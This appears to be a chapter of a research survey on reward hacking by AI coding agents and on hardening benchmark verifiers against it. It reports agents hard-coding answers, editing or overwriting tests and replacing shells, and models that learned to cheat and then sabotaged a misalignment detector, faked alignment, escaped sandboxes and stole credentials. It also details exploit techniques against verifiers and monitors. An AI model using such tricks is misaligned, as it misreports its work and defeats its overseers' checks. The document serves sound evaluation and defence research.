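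Models cheat more when honest work cannot pass. *EVILGENIE* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave coding agents 154 hard programming problems, each in a folder with most of its tests and the script that ran them. The agents could read and edit everything there. Nine problems had unfair tests that rejected valid answers or contradicted the instructions. One of these problems asked for any pair of numbers meeting certain conditions, but for one input its test accepted only (20250126, 1). The table counts an agent as cheating if it hard-coded answers or altered the tests before running them.

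| Agent | Cheated on fair problems | Cheated on unfair problems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Codex with GPT-5 | 1 of 145 | 4 of 9 |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4 | 3 of 145 | 3 of 9 |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 of 145 | 2 of 9 |

Nine problems are too few to rank the agents, but all three agents cheated far more often on the unfair problems than on the fair ones. Claude Code also submitted shortcuts on about a fifth of the fair problems, such as a program that solved small inputs and printed 0 for large ones. Gabor and colleagues counted these separately because a partial solution may be an agent's best effort. Three of the shortcuts passed every test, including the hidden ones.

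The audits of SWE-bench found many tests that reject correct work. An honest model loses a point when such a test is used in an evaluation, but if the test is used in training, cheating can be the only behaviour that earns a reward.

Some evaluators deliberately use impossible problems, so that any pass must come from cheating. *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that model's cheating rates as 37.5% in one condition and 20.0% in another, the lowest of the models compared. These rates cannot be compared with those for o3, because o3's tasks had honest solutions.

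Longer optimisation also produces more hacking, even when nobody is training the model. In *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, agents repeatedly rewrote a program to improve its score on a public set of tests. The share of cases in which the score improved without any gain on hidden tasks rose from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100. This measure includes ordinary overfitting as well as deliberate cheating.

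### Wrong fixes in public training data

Companies rarely publish their training environments, but some researchers release their training data. Rajan audited the attempts used to train SWE-agent-LM-32B, an open coding model. Its developers trained it to imitate 5,016 recorded attempts at software repairs, each kept because its code change passed the task's tests. This is supervised training, not reinforcement learning, but the tests still determined which behaviour the model would copy.

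The audit ran 873 of these changes, one per task, alongside the task's reference fix, excluding any change identical to that fix. The counts fall quickly as the standard of proof gets stricter.

| Finding | Changes | Share of 873 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Behaves differently from the reference fix on some input | 530 | 60.7% |
| Behaves differently on a case the issue describes | 169 | 19.4% |
| Judged a wrong fix by a model review | 60 | 6.9% |

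The 6.9% is so much lower than the 19.4% because the review judged 91 of the 169 changes harmless, and another 18 remained unclear. The harmless changes listed results in another order, formatted them differently or drew different random numbers. Fifteen of them followed the issue more closely than the reference fix did.

Some of the wrong fixes were serious. One detected the random seeds used in the tests and returned answers from a table. Another removed security checks from a login service.

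A second model reviewed the same 169 changes and labelled 56 of the 60 as wrong too, along with 32 others. The share of wrong fixes is 6.4% counting only those that both models labelled wrong, and 10.5% counting those that either did. No person labelled any of the cases.

The same method gave similar results for R2E-Gym, another public training set. Of 485 changes, 81 (16.7%) differed on a described case, and the review judged 26 (5.4%) wrong. In a third set, Nvidia's Open-SWE-Traces, a stricter review judged 9 of 384 (2.3%) wrong. The audit measures how much wrong code the tests let into the data, not what the model learned from it.

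### From cheating to other misbehaviour

A model that learns one exploit may get better at finding others. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes two open models that researchers fine-tuned on examples of exploits and then tested on 13 types absent from the training data. The models were about equally able to find these new exploits, each finding about 35% of them when told to look, but GPT-OSS 20B was more inclined to cheat without that instruction. It did so in about 25% of cases, compared with fewer than 5% for Qwen 3 32B.

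In November 2025 Anthropic published a study of what else a model learns when it learns to cheat. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, the researchers started with a pretrained model and supplied it with hints for gaming its reward. They then trained it on real coding tasks, and it learned to cheat, as they had expected.

The model also began to misbehave in ways it had not been trained to. It considered harmful goals, cooperated with imaginary bad actors and pretended to share its developers' aims. When the researchers asked it to help with code for the study, it wrote a deliberately weak tool for detecting misalignment. Further training on human feedback made it behave well in chat, but it remained misaligned in programming tasks.

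The hints made cheating more likely than in an ordinary run, so the study shows what cheating can lead to but doesn't measure how often that happens. At the UK AI Security Institute, Golechha, Black and Bloom followed up this work in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* and found some of the same effect outside a company's production training.

Anthropic researchers Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) later tried a larger version in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*. They trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 production environments that they knew to be exploitable. They consider this a plausible stand-in for a training run whose developers made little effort to prevent reward hacking.

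In simulated cybersecurity tests, the model broke out of its restricted environment, stole credentials and attacked outside companies' systems to get an answer key. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward. Before this training, the model never made an unauthorised attack. That comparison alone doesn't show how much of the difference is due to cheating and how much to the large amount of additional reinforcement learning.

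Unlike the 2025 model, this one showed no sign of sabotaging research. It appeared aligned whenever there was no clear grader or no harmful action would raise its score. The 2025 model may have learned something like a general disregard for rules, while this one may have learned to do almost anything for a high score. The latter is harder to detect because a test of ordinary good behaviour may not include anything the model treats as a score.

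### Telling the model that cheating is allowed

In the 2025 study, Anthropic also changed the training prompt while leaving the exploits in place. It strictly warned the model against reward hacking in some prompts and told it that hacking was acceptable in others. The Decoder reports that the warnings led to much more misalignment, while the permission greatly reduced it.

The proposed explanation is that if the prompt forbids cheating and a cheat still earns a reward, training reinforces disobedience along with the exploit. If the prompt permits cheating, the same program breaks no rule, so rewarding it does not reinforce disobedience. The forum post *Maybe we should pretrain on synthetic data about good-but-reward-hacking AIs* explains this in terms of character. Earlier training makes a model confident that it is a good AI, and good AIs do not cheat, so a model that sees itself cheating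 has reason to revise that belief.

This technique is called *inoculation prompting*. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple version for code that cheats on tests, in which the training prompt tells the model to "hard‑code the solution to pass the tests." The model learned less of this behaviour when the prompt requested it during training.

The prompt's main advantage over patching is that developers do not need to know what the exploit is. The prompt applies to every attempt, including those that use an undiscovered exploit, so it can limit the harm when patching fails. Anthropic says this is why it uses the technique in training Claude.

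However, it does not repair the metric, so the model still earns rewards for wrong programs and may not learn the task. The forum post also cites models that stayed somewhat misaligned after this kind of training and others that kept cheating, including in a public benchmark of training interventions.

### Penalising or discarding flagged attempts

Developers can also run a monitor during training and either penalise the attempts it flags or discard them. Wong, Engels and Nanda compared these options on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026). In their coding environment, a program earned a reward of 0.5 for compiling and another 3 for passing the tests, but it could replace the function that ran the tests. Without a monitor, cheating became the dominant strategy in all ten training runs.

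Suppose an honest attempt solves the problem 35% of the time, and a monitor is right 90% of the time and makes its errors at random. The penalty for a flagged attempt is 3. The average rewards are then as follows.

| Intervention | Honest attempt | Cheating attempt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 = 1.55 | 0.5 + 3 = 3.5 |
| Penalise flagged attempts | 1.55 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25 | 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8 |
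| Discard flagged attempts | 1.55 for those kept | 3.5 for those kept |

With the penalty, honest work gets a higher average reward than cheating, unless honest attempts succeed less than 20% of the time. Discarding makes rewarded cheating ten times rarer, but the cheats that get through still receive the full reward of 3.5.

In the experiments, simulated monitors with random errors worked well even at 70% accuracy. Penalties based on real monitors, which were language-model judges and probes of the model's activations, did worse, and most of those runs still ended in cheating. Some models learned to exploit flaws in the monitor.

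Small or infrequent penalties did not reduce cheating. When penalties had double weight and rose with the monitor's score, 40% of runs collapsed until the model produced only incorrect answers. Discarding worked better than penalising when the monitor was a probe, but brought no benefit when it was a judge.

A judge's accuracy before training was a poor predictor of its usefulness. Four judges did about equally well on a fixed set of examples, but the model solved 19.4% of problems after training with GLM 5.1 as the judge and 12.7% after training with Qwen3 235B.

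Adding easier problems reduced cheating even without a monitor. When Wong and colleagues mixed in enough to raise the initial success rate from 20% to 49%, cheating took over in 60% of unmonitored runs instead of all of them, and it started about 70 steps later. A correct answer gets the same reward as a cheat, so when correct answers are frequent, a cheat has less of an advantage over the other attempts at the same problem. In Kevin's training on GPU code, by contrast, a lone exploit among failed attempts got the strongest reinforcement.

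In two other environments, the researchers then combined a stronger judge, a lower flagging threshold and easier problems. In medical chat, where the model could earn reward by agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis, this cut such answers by 23.2 percentage points compared with no monitor, without reducing performance. In a task that rewarded detailed biographies, the model could raise its score by inventing facts, and the combination cut the rate of this by 86.2 points. A similar combination with a probe cut it by only 9 points.

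A monitor can reduce cheating if it detects enough of it. Changing the prompt doesn't depend on detecting cheating, but it mainly limits what else the model learns from cheating.

### Does repairing the tests help?

METR suggests that developers can also use a monitor to detect exploits and then patch the scoring code instead of punishing the model. The benefit depends on how much harm the faulty tests were doing, and one careful experiment found that they did very little.

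In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 250 short Python problems from the MBPP dataset. One group of runs used the original tests, about three per problem, and the other used about 105 automatically generated tests per problem. Everything else was the same, and Zhang fixed the main analysis before collecting the data.

After 400 steps, the runs with the stronger tests were ahead by only 0.20 percentage points on new problems. The statistical upper limit on that lead was 0.75 points, below the 1.5 points that Zhang had set in advance as the largest acceptable loss. The difference also stayed within that margin for two other small models.

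The original tests were faulty. They raised the training reward by 8.37 points, and in 2,821 cases they rewarded a program that failed the stronger tests. Zhang classified all of these cases and found that 48% of the programs were wrong. Many of the others had failed because of faults in the stronger tests or limits on running time.

Training apparently did not make the problem worse. The untrained models already wrote the same kinds of wrong program, and the share of rewards going to these programs did not grow. As in Kevin's training, an attempt's reward counts only relative to the rest of its group, here eight attempts at one problem, so training does not favor a wrong program when a correct one also passes. All the passing programs were wrong in only 12% to 14% of the groups that had at least one pass.

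*Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents* (2026), by contrast, reports that repairing the tests during training cut reward hacks from an average of 36.9% of attempts over 160 training steps to 0.3% or less. The models trained with repairs genuinely solved 19.0% to 19.7% of new tasks, compared with 9.5% for the model trained without them.

The most likely explanation is that the experiments involved different kinds of fault. Zhang's wrong programs looked like honest attempts, and a mistake that passes three weak tests on one problem usually doesn't help on the next. A trick such as replacing the test function works on every problem, so each success reinforces the same behaviour and training does less to teach the model the task. The experiments also differ in other ways, and Zhang makes no claim about larger models or longer training. Still, the results suggest that developers with limited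 time should first repair faults that a single trick can exploit across many tasks.

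## Automated attackers that test and repair the tests

People often find such faults by chance, when a score looks too good. Zhong and colleagues say organisers usually respond by hand, removing the offending submission and patching only that verifier. Language models can instead look for exploits before anyone relies on the verifier, and can also write the patches. This is a form of *hardening*, changing a verifier so that it rejects exploits but still accepts correct solutions. Researchers judge the result mainly by the *exploit rate*, the share of deliberate attempts to cheat the verifier that succeed.

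### The hacker–fixer loop

Zhong and colleagues propose a method with three agents: a hacker, a fixer and a solver. Before the first round, the solver gets up to four honest attempts at the task. If all four fail, the researchers drop the task, because they could not tell whether a later patch had blocked honest work. Each round then has three steps.

1. The hacker tries to earn full reward without solving the task. It has up to three attempts, and after a failure it can read a summary of what it tried.
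2. The fixer reads the record of the successful exploit and edits the verifier to block it. It can't change the task's instructions.
3. The solver attempts the task honestly under the new verifier. If it passes, the patch stays. If it fails, the system discards the patch, and the fixer tries again with a record of what went wrong.

The loop stops when all three attacks in a round fail, or after ten rounds. It repeats because many tasks have several exploits, and the hacker may not look for another until the first stops working.

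The loop's hacker can read the verifier's code, while the agents that a verifier has to withstand normally see only the task. The hacker can therefore target particular checks instead of guessing, so a weak model may find faults that only a stronger one would find without the code. A hacker on KernelBench used this access to come up with the idea of slowing the reference program. After eight rounds of attacks, the hacker loses access to the code, so the last attacks resemble ordinary use.

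Fixers can also share their patches. Tasks in one benchmark often run the same verifier code, so a hundred separate fixers would waste effort writing the same patch. Patches that don't depend on any particular task go into a shared store. When new ones appear, the other fixers spend a round importing them, without an attack. These rounds don't count towards the ten, and the KernelBench run had 14 rounds in total. In that run, fixers working on 45 of the 100 tasks contributed 171 changes. The final verifier for the first task contained patches from 13 other tasks and none from its own.

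### How many tasks were exploitable

Zhong and colleagues first measured how common the problem was by auditing 1,968 terminal tasks in the same way as Zeng and colleagues, using three frontier models that could not see the verifiers. Of the 4,848 runs that passed, a judge classified 75% as exploits and the rest as honest solutions. The exploits occurred in 323 tasks, or 16% of those audited.

The team released the exploitable tasks and the recorded runs as a dataset. *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026) counts 331 exploitable tasks, while Zeng and colleagues count 409 of 1,860. All three papers report 3,632 exploiting runs, so they probably describe the same attacks. The two larger audits also agree on 238 exploitable tasks from one benchmark, SETA, and differ only on the Terminal Bench family. Its versions share many tasks, so different ways of removing duplicates may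 explain the gap, though neither paper says so. For Terminal Bench 2.0, one paper counts 13 of 89 tasks as exploitable and the other counts 47.

Many of the exploits are simple. One task was to write a program that reads diagnostic data from disks and reports their health. The test files had names such as "failing_hdd", so the agent ignored the data and reported whatever the name suggested. Another task required a setting that makes a service wait for its disk. The agent added the setting as a comment, which has no effect, but the verifier accepted it because the verifier only searched for the text.

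Bercovich and colleagues point out that these exploits are specific to individual tasks, which makes them harder to patch than a flaw in shared code. They also tested whether a judge could spot cheating from the record of a run. The judge had a 0.97 chance of rating a random cheating run as more suspicious than a random honest one when the model's reasoning was visible, and a 0.92 chance when it was not.

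### Different results on two benchmarks

Zhong and colleagues ran the loop on KernelBench and on 77 Terminal Bench tasks. The hacker and the fixer were both Gemini 3 Flash, a small, fast model. Stronger models then attacked the finished verifiers without seeing the code, in some attempts with a description of a publicly known exploit and in others with no help.

| | KernelBench, before | KernelBench, after | Terminal Bench, before | Terminal Bench, after |
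| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Known exploits (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 62% | 0% | 50% | 39% |
| Unaided attacks (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 76% | 0% | 39% | 17% |
| Unaided attacks (Claude Opus 4.7) | 61% | 0% | – | – |
| Honest attempts accepted (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 98% | 98% | 76% | 65% |

The KernelBench figures come from one task, multiplying two square matrices. The researchers considered one enough because all 100 tasks use the same verifier, so a flaw in its timer or its comparison of outputs affects them all. A weakness specific to another task, such as an answer that hardly depends on the input, would not show up in this test.

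The shared verifier also helps explain the better result on KernelBench. A hundred hackers were in effect attacking one program, and every fixer could use what the others had learned. Terminal Bench tasks share some start-up code, but each has its own tests, so most of the work starts again for each task.

All eight known exploits for Terminal Bench also tamper with the environment that runs the tests, which the fixer could barely protect. The tests ran in the same container (an isolated software environment) as the agent, with the same permissions. An agent can, for example, replace the command shell that should run the tests with a program that writes a passing score, so improving the tests does not help. In the most successful exploit, the agent leaves a program running in the background that overwrites the test script when it arrives. This worked in 87% of attempts before hardening and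 73% afterwards.

For some tasks, no test can work. One task asks the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, so that nobody can recover the contents. From inside the container, the result looks the same as an ordinary deletion.

Some patches helped the attackers. In one comparison, the researchers ran the loop on Terminal Bench with a hacker that could not read the verifier. Known exploits succeeded 51% of the time against the patched verifiers, compared with 43% against the originals, counting only runs that a judge confirmed as exploits. The hacker had never tried the kind of attack these exploits use, so no patch addressed it. The researchers think the patches also added new shell commands for the exploits to hijack.

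### Patches that reject honest work

A verifier that rejects every attempt, honest or not, has an exploit rate of 0%, and the KernelBench loop produced one. To save money, Zhong and colleagues had replaced the solver with the benchmark's reference program, which always gives the same correct solution. The final verifier accepted that program but rejected every honest attempt by both Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7.

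One cause was a patch that stopped submitted code from inspecting the program that had called it. Some exploits need to do this, but so does `load_inline`, the standard PyTorch function for adding custom GPU code and the method shown in the task's own instructions. The reference program never calls `load_inline`, so the check could not reveal the damage. In round 11, a fixer happened to test an honest program of its own, saw it fail and narrowed the patch. The verifier then accepted 94% of Gemini's honest attempts. Two rounds later it was again rejecting all of them, because the fixer had re-imported the broad version of the patch from the shared store.

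The 98% in the table comes from an extra repair made after the loop ended. The researchers showed the fixer one honest program that failed and asked for the smallest edit that would let it pass. The exploit rates stayed at 0%. But when they made the same edit to the verifier from round five, Gemini's unaided exploit rate rose from 0% to 61%. That earlier verifier had looked secure because it rejected almost everything.

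On Terminal Bench, a language model did act as the solver, but the share of honest attempts that the verifiers accepted still fell by 11 percentage points. In one task, where the agent had to debug a statistical model, the fixer added a test that compared the agent's calculation with a reference. The test stopped agents from faking success but also rejected legitimate variants of the method. The solver makes only one attempt per patch, so a patch that blocks half of all honest solutions still has a good chance of being accepted.

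Rajan measured how reliable machine-written tests are by having Claude Sonnet 4 write tests to block known exploits on SWE-bench Verified. A useful test must accept the reference fix and reject the exploit, which is easy to check by running the test. Of 105 tests that gave a clear result on the reference fix, 65 (61.9%) rejected it. Many of these were wrong. One required a function to decode special characters in web pages, although the function's purpose is to encode them.

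A language model then judged whether each test blocked its exploit. Rajan could check 61 of its positive verdicts by running the tests, and 30 were wrong. In 14 of these cases the test rejected the reference fix, and in the other 16 it accepted both the fix and the exploit. Discarding tests that reject the reference fix removes only the first kind of error. In the runs with this filter, the judge was still wrong in 16 of 42 checkable cases. In the run without it, the judge reported that 7 of 8 exploitable tasks were repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one repair.

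The checks also exposed a mistake in Rajan's own software that had produced no error message. A later run had overwritten the file of exploits, so in three of the four repair runs the model wrote tests against 20 exploit texts, 19 of which were not the verified ones.

Machine-written repairs do much better when they are kept or discarded based on the results of running them. Rajan later found 324 wrong fixes in the training data of SWE-agent-LM-32B and, for 290 of them, obtained a working test that the reference fix passes and the wrong fix fails. Like any added test, these may reject correct work. New tests for eight DeepSWE tasks rejected 31 of 437 code changes that had previously passed. Model reviewers had judged 12 of the 31 wrong, and nobody had reviewed the other 19.

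Zeng and colleagues use three checks to keep patches from rejecting honest solutions. A model reviews each patch for changes to what the task requires, the system replays recorded honest solutions, and a new solver attempts the task without hints. The last two checks find different faults. On a task to build an image classifier, one patch accepted all 11 recorded solutions but rejected a new one that needed a file the patch had removed. With all three checks, patching lowered Claude Opus 5's honest success rate on Terminal Bench from 93.1% to 91.2%. Without them, the rate fell to 71.2%.

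### Flaws in the design of a benchmark

The Terminal Bench exploits that replace the shell depend more on how the benchmark is built than on any single test. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces BenchJack, a coding agent that looks for flaws of this kind. It reads a benchmark's code, works out where the tested agent's output reaches the verifier, lists the flaws and writes an exploit. The exploit must run the benchmark the official way, without altering the verifier beforehand, and can use only information and actions available to an agent during the test.

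The researchers first grouped past incidents into eight patterns.

| Flaw pattern | Example |
| --- | --- |
| The agent and the verifier share an environment | SWE-bench Verified loads a test-settings file that the agent can add |
| The agent can reach the answers | NetArena's public repository contains 5,000 questions with their answers |
| The verifier runs the agent's text as code | In AgentBench, an answer could replace the function that compares answers |
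| A judge can mistake the answer for instructions | WebArena inserted answers into the judge's prompt without marking them off |
| Text matching is too loose | One WebArena answer listing 0 to 999, "yes" and "no" matched many short answers |
| The scoring logic has gaps | MLE-bench did not count a crash in its grader as a failure |
| The verifier trusts results the agent can write | FrontierSWE read the score from a file that the agent could fill in first |
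| The agent has unnecessary permissions | An AgentBench container ran with administrator rights and access to the host's container controls |

They turned these patterns into a checklist of 30 yes-or-no questions for benchmark designers. The questions include whether the verifier runs outside the agent's container, whether it ever executes text from the agent, and whether any task gives points for an empty answer.

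BenchJack reported 219 flaws in ten widely used benchmarks. Not all could be exploited alone, but on nine of the ten benchmarks its exploits scored nearly 100% without solving a single task. On SWE-bench Verified, a nine-line settings file made the testing software report every test as passed on all 500 tasks. The file is part of the code change that the agent submits, so running the tests in a fresh copy of the project would not remove it. Buntz (2026) reports in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* that in an earlier demonstration by the same Berkeley group, an agent scored 100% on six of eight benchmarks, about 98% on GAIA and 73% on OSWorld, again without solving any tasks.

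Wang and colleagues then had a coding agent patch each benchmark and ran BenchJack on all of them again, whether or not anyone had reported a new exploit. Their results therefore come close to measuring how often patches fail. The patches stopped almost all of the original exploits, but BenchJack found new ones, and the share of exploitable tasks fell by more than half on only four of the ten benchmarks.

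| Benchmark | Tasks exploited after one round of patches | How the new exploit worked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierSWE | 17 of 17 | supplied the copy of Python that the patch trusted |
| MLE-bench | 74 of 75 | matched test questions to public data containing the answers |
| SkillsBench | 79 of 88 | made fake programs larger than the size the patch searched for |
| NetArena | 3,487 of 5,030 | altered a software library used in scoring |
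| SWE-bench Pro | 171 of 731 | moved the settings file into a subfolder, or replaced Python |
| AgentBench | 135 of 903 | replaced the programs that ran the checks |
| OSWorld | 29 of 369 | waited a few steps before declaring a task impossible |

Several of these closely resemble the blocked exploit. The SkillsBench patch deleted suspicious programs smaller than 4 kilobytes, so BenchJack padded them past that size with comments. OSWorld includes some impossible tasks, and an agent could originally get full marks on them by giving up immediately. The patch required the agent to act before giving up, but waiting counted as an action.

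More rounds helped on the four benchmarks where the first round had worked: SWE-bench Pro, AgentBench, OSWorld and WebArena. After three rounds, fewer than 10% of tasks on each were exploitable, and BenchJack could no longer exploit any on OSWorld or WebArena. The researchers attribute this to the benchmarks' better original designs, which kept the agent more isolated and read its output in a strict format.

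In other benchmarks, the flaw was often in how the evaluation was set up. On FrontierSWE, the agent fully controls the container in which the verifier later runs, so any check the patch adds must rely on programs the agent may have replaced. Only running the verifier in a separate container would solve this. MLE-bench takes its tasks from public competitions, and the agent can download the original data.

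### Moving the verifier out of reach

Zeng and colleagues make this separation before running the loop. The agent and the verifier work in separate containers, and the system copies only the files that count as the agent's answer into the verifier's container. A weaker model, GPT-5.6 Luna or GPT-5.6 Terra depending on the benchmark, then acts as both hacker and fixer for up to 15 rounds. The fixer can change both the tests and the list of copied files.

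They tested the result with stronger attackers that had three levels of information. The table gives the exploit rates for Claude Opus 5 on 102 Terminal Bench tasks and 53 KernelBench tasks.

| Benchmark | What the attacker could read | Original | After separation | After the loop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Terminal Bench | only the task | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Terminal Bench | known exploits | 95.4% | 18.3% | 5.2% |
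| Terminal Bench | the verifier's code | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |
| KernelBench | only the task | 93.1% | 3.1% | 0% |
| KernelBench | known exploits | 67.9% | 3.8% | 0% |
| KernelBench | the verifier's code | 98.1% | 92.5% | 81.1% |

On Terminal Bench, separation accounts for most of the drop in how often known exploits work. When the researchers ran the loop without separation, known exploits still worked 82.0% of the time. This supports the explanation that the shared container was the main obstacle in the earlier study. On KernelBench, the verifier has to run the agent's kernel to time it, so separation also includes a timer in another process.

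Separation does little against an attacker that can read the verifier's code. The loop lowers the attacker's success rate further, but on Terminal Bench the gains shrink over successive rounds. The rate was 76.8% after two rounds, 72.9% after five, 67.0% after ten and 63.1% after 15. In 71.6% of the tasks, at least one of three attempts still succeeded.

The repeated search finds faults that a single large repair misses. For comparison, the researchers collected up to 15 successful attacks on each task and then repaired the verifier once. This left the attack success rate at 83.3% for attackers who could read the code. Skipping the checks that protect honest solutions lowered it to 72.5%, but also reduced honest successes by about a tenth.

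One KernelBench task, which asks for a faster way to average a large table of numbers, shows how such a search proceeds.

| What the hacker did | How the fixer blocked it |
| --- | --- |
| Replaced the saved correct answers with zeros and returned zeros | copied only the solution file across |
| Read the saved correct answers | ran the kernel before those answers existed |
| Changed the reference program | put it where the kernel had no permission to write |
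| Gave correct answers when checked and zeros when timed | checked every timed answer |
| Calculated the answer once and reused it in later timed runs | used new input for every run |

This patch cycle went through five exploits and five patches, and stopped because the next three attacks failed. Those failures show that the hacker could no longer find exploits, but the verifier may still have some.

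Hardening is fairly cheap. Running the models costs about $1.45 per Terminal Bench task and $4.42 per KernelBench task, not counting some of the judging and review. Terminal Bench's official repository has adopted an earlier version of the loop to look for exploits in its tasks.

### What an exploit rate of 0% means

Both studies reached a 0% attack success rate on KernelBench, but once attackers could read the verifier's code, Opus 5 cheated in 81.1% of attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol in 62.9%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 44.0%. A 0% rate therefore applies only to the attackers tested and what they knew. The share of exploitable tasks on SWE-bench also depended on which model was attacking.

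Zhong and colleagues consider attackers who can't see the verifier's code to be the realistic case, because agents in an evaluation or in training usually see only the task. That is often true, but many benchmarks publish their verifiers, and OpenAI's o3 could read the whole scoring function in METR's RE-Bench tests. Zhong and colleagues also argue that a hacker and an agent from the same generation of models will tend to think of the same exploits, so the hacker is unlikely to miss what the agent would find. This helps less against exploits devised by people. Human researchers found all the known Terminal Bench exploits, and the loop reduced the success of those exploits much less than the success of attacks the models devised.

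The loop's result can be badly wrong when its hacker is weak. In one version of the KernelBench experiment, the hacker could not read the verifier and the fixers shared nothing. The loop classified the verifier as robust after two rounds because three attacks in a row had failed. Claude Opus 4.7 then cheated successfully in 61% of attempts, the same rate as before hardening.

The number of attempts also matters, because if an exploit works 20% of the time, three attempts will all fail about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). After hardening, Opus 5 failed in all three unaided attempts on 201 of the 295 tasks it had previously exploited across Terminal Bench, KernelBench and SETA. Some of those 201 tasks are probably still exploitable. In the first KernelBench study, each model made 49 unaided attempts. If 49 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 6%, at 95%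 confidence.

A much lower rate can matter in training, because training reinforces every success. Suppose an exploit occurs once in 1,000 attempts. A test with 49 attempts would miss it 95% of the time, but it would occur about 100 times in a training run with 100,000 attempts.

The KernelBench results also depend on what counts as a successful attack. Zhong and colleagues required a reported speedup of at least 12x, partly to exclude some kernels that gained speed from lower precision, which may be legitimate. Zeng and colleagues required at least 10x. Both studies therefore count a kernel with a false 5x speedup as a failed attack, although it would receive an excellent score on the benchmark and a large reward in training.

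Automated attackers can also miss faults that another method finds. Rajan had Claude Sonnet 5.5 attack the graders of Terminal-Bench-Science, a benchmark of scientific tasks, for up to an hour per task. The model failed on all 61 tasks that it finished. Rajan then took the correct outputs for 40 tasks and corrupted them in known ways, for example by rescaling the numbers, adding noise or shuffling rows. The graders for five tasks accepted outputs that were clearly wrong. One grader gave full marks to tables in which every location the agent had to find was "not a number", because it checked only the number of rows and the smallest value.

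## Trivial baselines and adversarial training where no program can check the answer

The hacker–fixer loops depend on running programs, but an explanation of a model's behaviour or a preference between two chat answers can't be run as a program. When an odd-looking explanation gets a high score, someone still has to decide whether it is bad or only unusual.

When no program can check the answer, researchers have two partial substitutes. One is to test the metric with a *trivial baseline*, a strategy that cannot have the measured quality, such as the constant answer that beat AlpacaEval. Researchers don't need to judge its output because they already know it is worthless. The other is to train the metric on deliberately bad answers, using some indirect sign that they are bad.

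Testing a metric with a trivial baseline can expose a flaw but cannot show that the metric is sound. If the baseline scores about as well as real systems, a high score is not evidence of quality. If it scores badly, the test has ruled out only that baseline. AlpacaEval, for example, would have passed a test that used plain self-praise as the baseline. A proof about α-gameability covers a whole class of strategies at once, but few metrics are simple enough for such a proof.

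### Sparse autoencoders

The most detailed example involves a tool for studying the inside of a language model. At each layer, the model represents text as a list of numbers, called its activations. Each number is hard to interpret because many unrelated things affect it. One hypothesis is that the model stores each concept as a direction in the space of activations, stores more concepts than there are numbers in the list, and uses only a few at a time.

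A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that researchers train to undo this packing. Its encoder turns the activations x into a much longer list z, in which almost every entry is zero. Its decoder then rebuilds x by adding up one direction d for each non-zero entry:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Each entry of z is called a *latent*. In one typical set-up for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, x has 2,304 numbers and z has 73,728, of which about 160 are non-zero. Ideally, one latent would respond to legal terms and another to DNA sequences, so that people could monitor or change each concept separately.

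The early scores measured how accurately the autoencoder rebuilt x and how few latents it used. Neither measures whether the directions match anything in the model. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) showed this on artificial data made from 3,200 known directions, some much more common than others. Four autoencoder designs each explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, almost all of them the most common ones.

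By then, researchers had added other scores, and a suite called SAEBench collects the main ones. All of these scores are indirect, because nobody knows the true features of a real language model.

| Metric | What it measures |
| --- | --- |
| Automated interpretability | whether a language model can predict where a latent responds, given another model's description of it |
| Sparse probing | how well one or a few latents identify a concept, such as the language of a text |
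| RAVEL (causal editing) | whether swapping latents can move Paris to Japan while its people still speak French |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | whether deleting latents linked to a misleading cue, such as gender, corrects a biased classifier |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | whether deleting the latents for one class harms only that class's classifier |

These additions were made to address what the early scores left out, not a known exploit, so they are not patches in the sense used here.

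### Random networks and random directions

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. These models contain no learned concepts, but in many settings the autoencoders' latents still scored about as well on automated interpretability as latents from trained models, especially for larger models.

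When Heap and colleagues gave each word a new random vector every time it appeared, the score dropped to roughly chance, so pure noise was not enough to produce a high score. The latents from random networks tended to respond to one or a few words, which makes them easy to describe and predict. The researchers therefore measured how widely each latent's activity spread over different words. This spread grew in later layers of trained models but not of random ones, so it could distinguish the two where the interpretability score could not.

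Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model and restricted the autoencoder instead. One baseline fixed the decoder's directions at random values, and another fixed the encoder. A third let each decoder direction move but kept its cosine similarity to its random starting point at 0.8 or more (1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle). The table gives results for one autoencoder design on Gemma 2 2B.

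| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Fixed random directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Directions kept near a random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Fixed random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

In the paper's headline comparison, the baselines scored 0.87 on interpretability against 0.90 with full training, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. However, these figures use the best baseline for each metric, and the fixed random directions that scored 0.69 on probing scored only 0.55 on editing. Across 30 comparisons, covering other layers and another language model, full training was significantly better on probing in 21 and on editing in 20.

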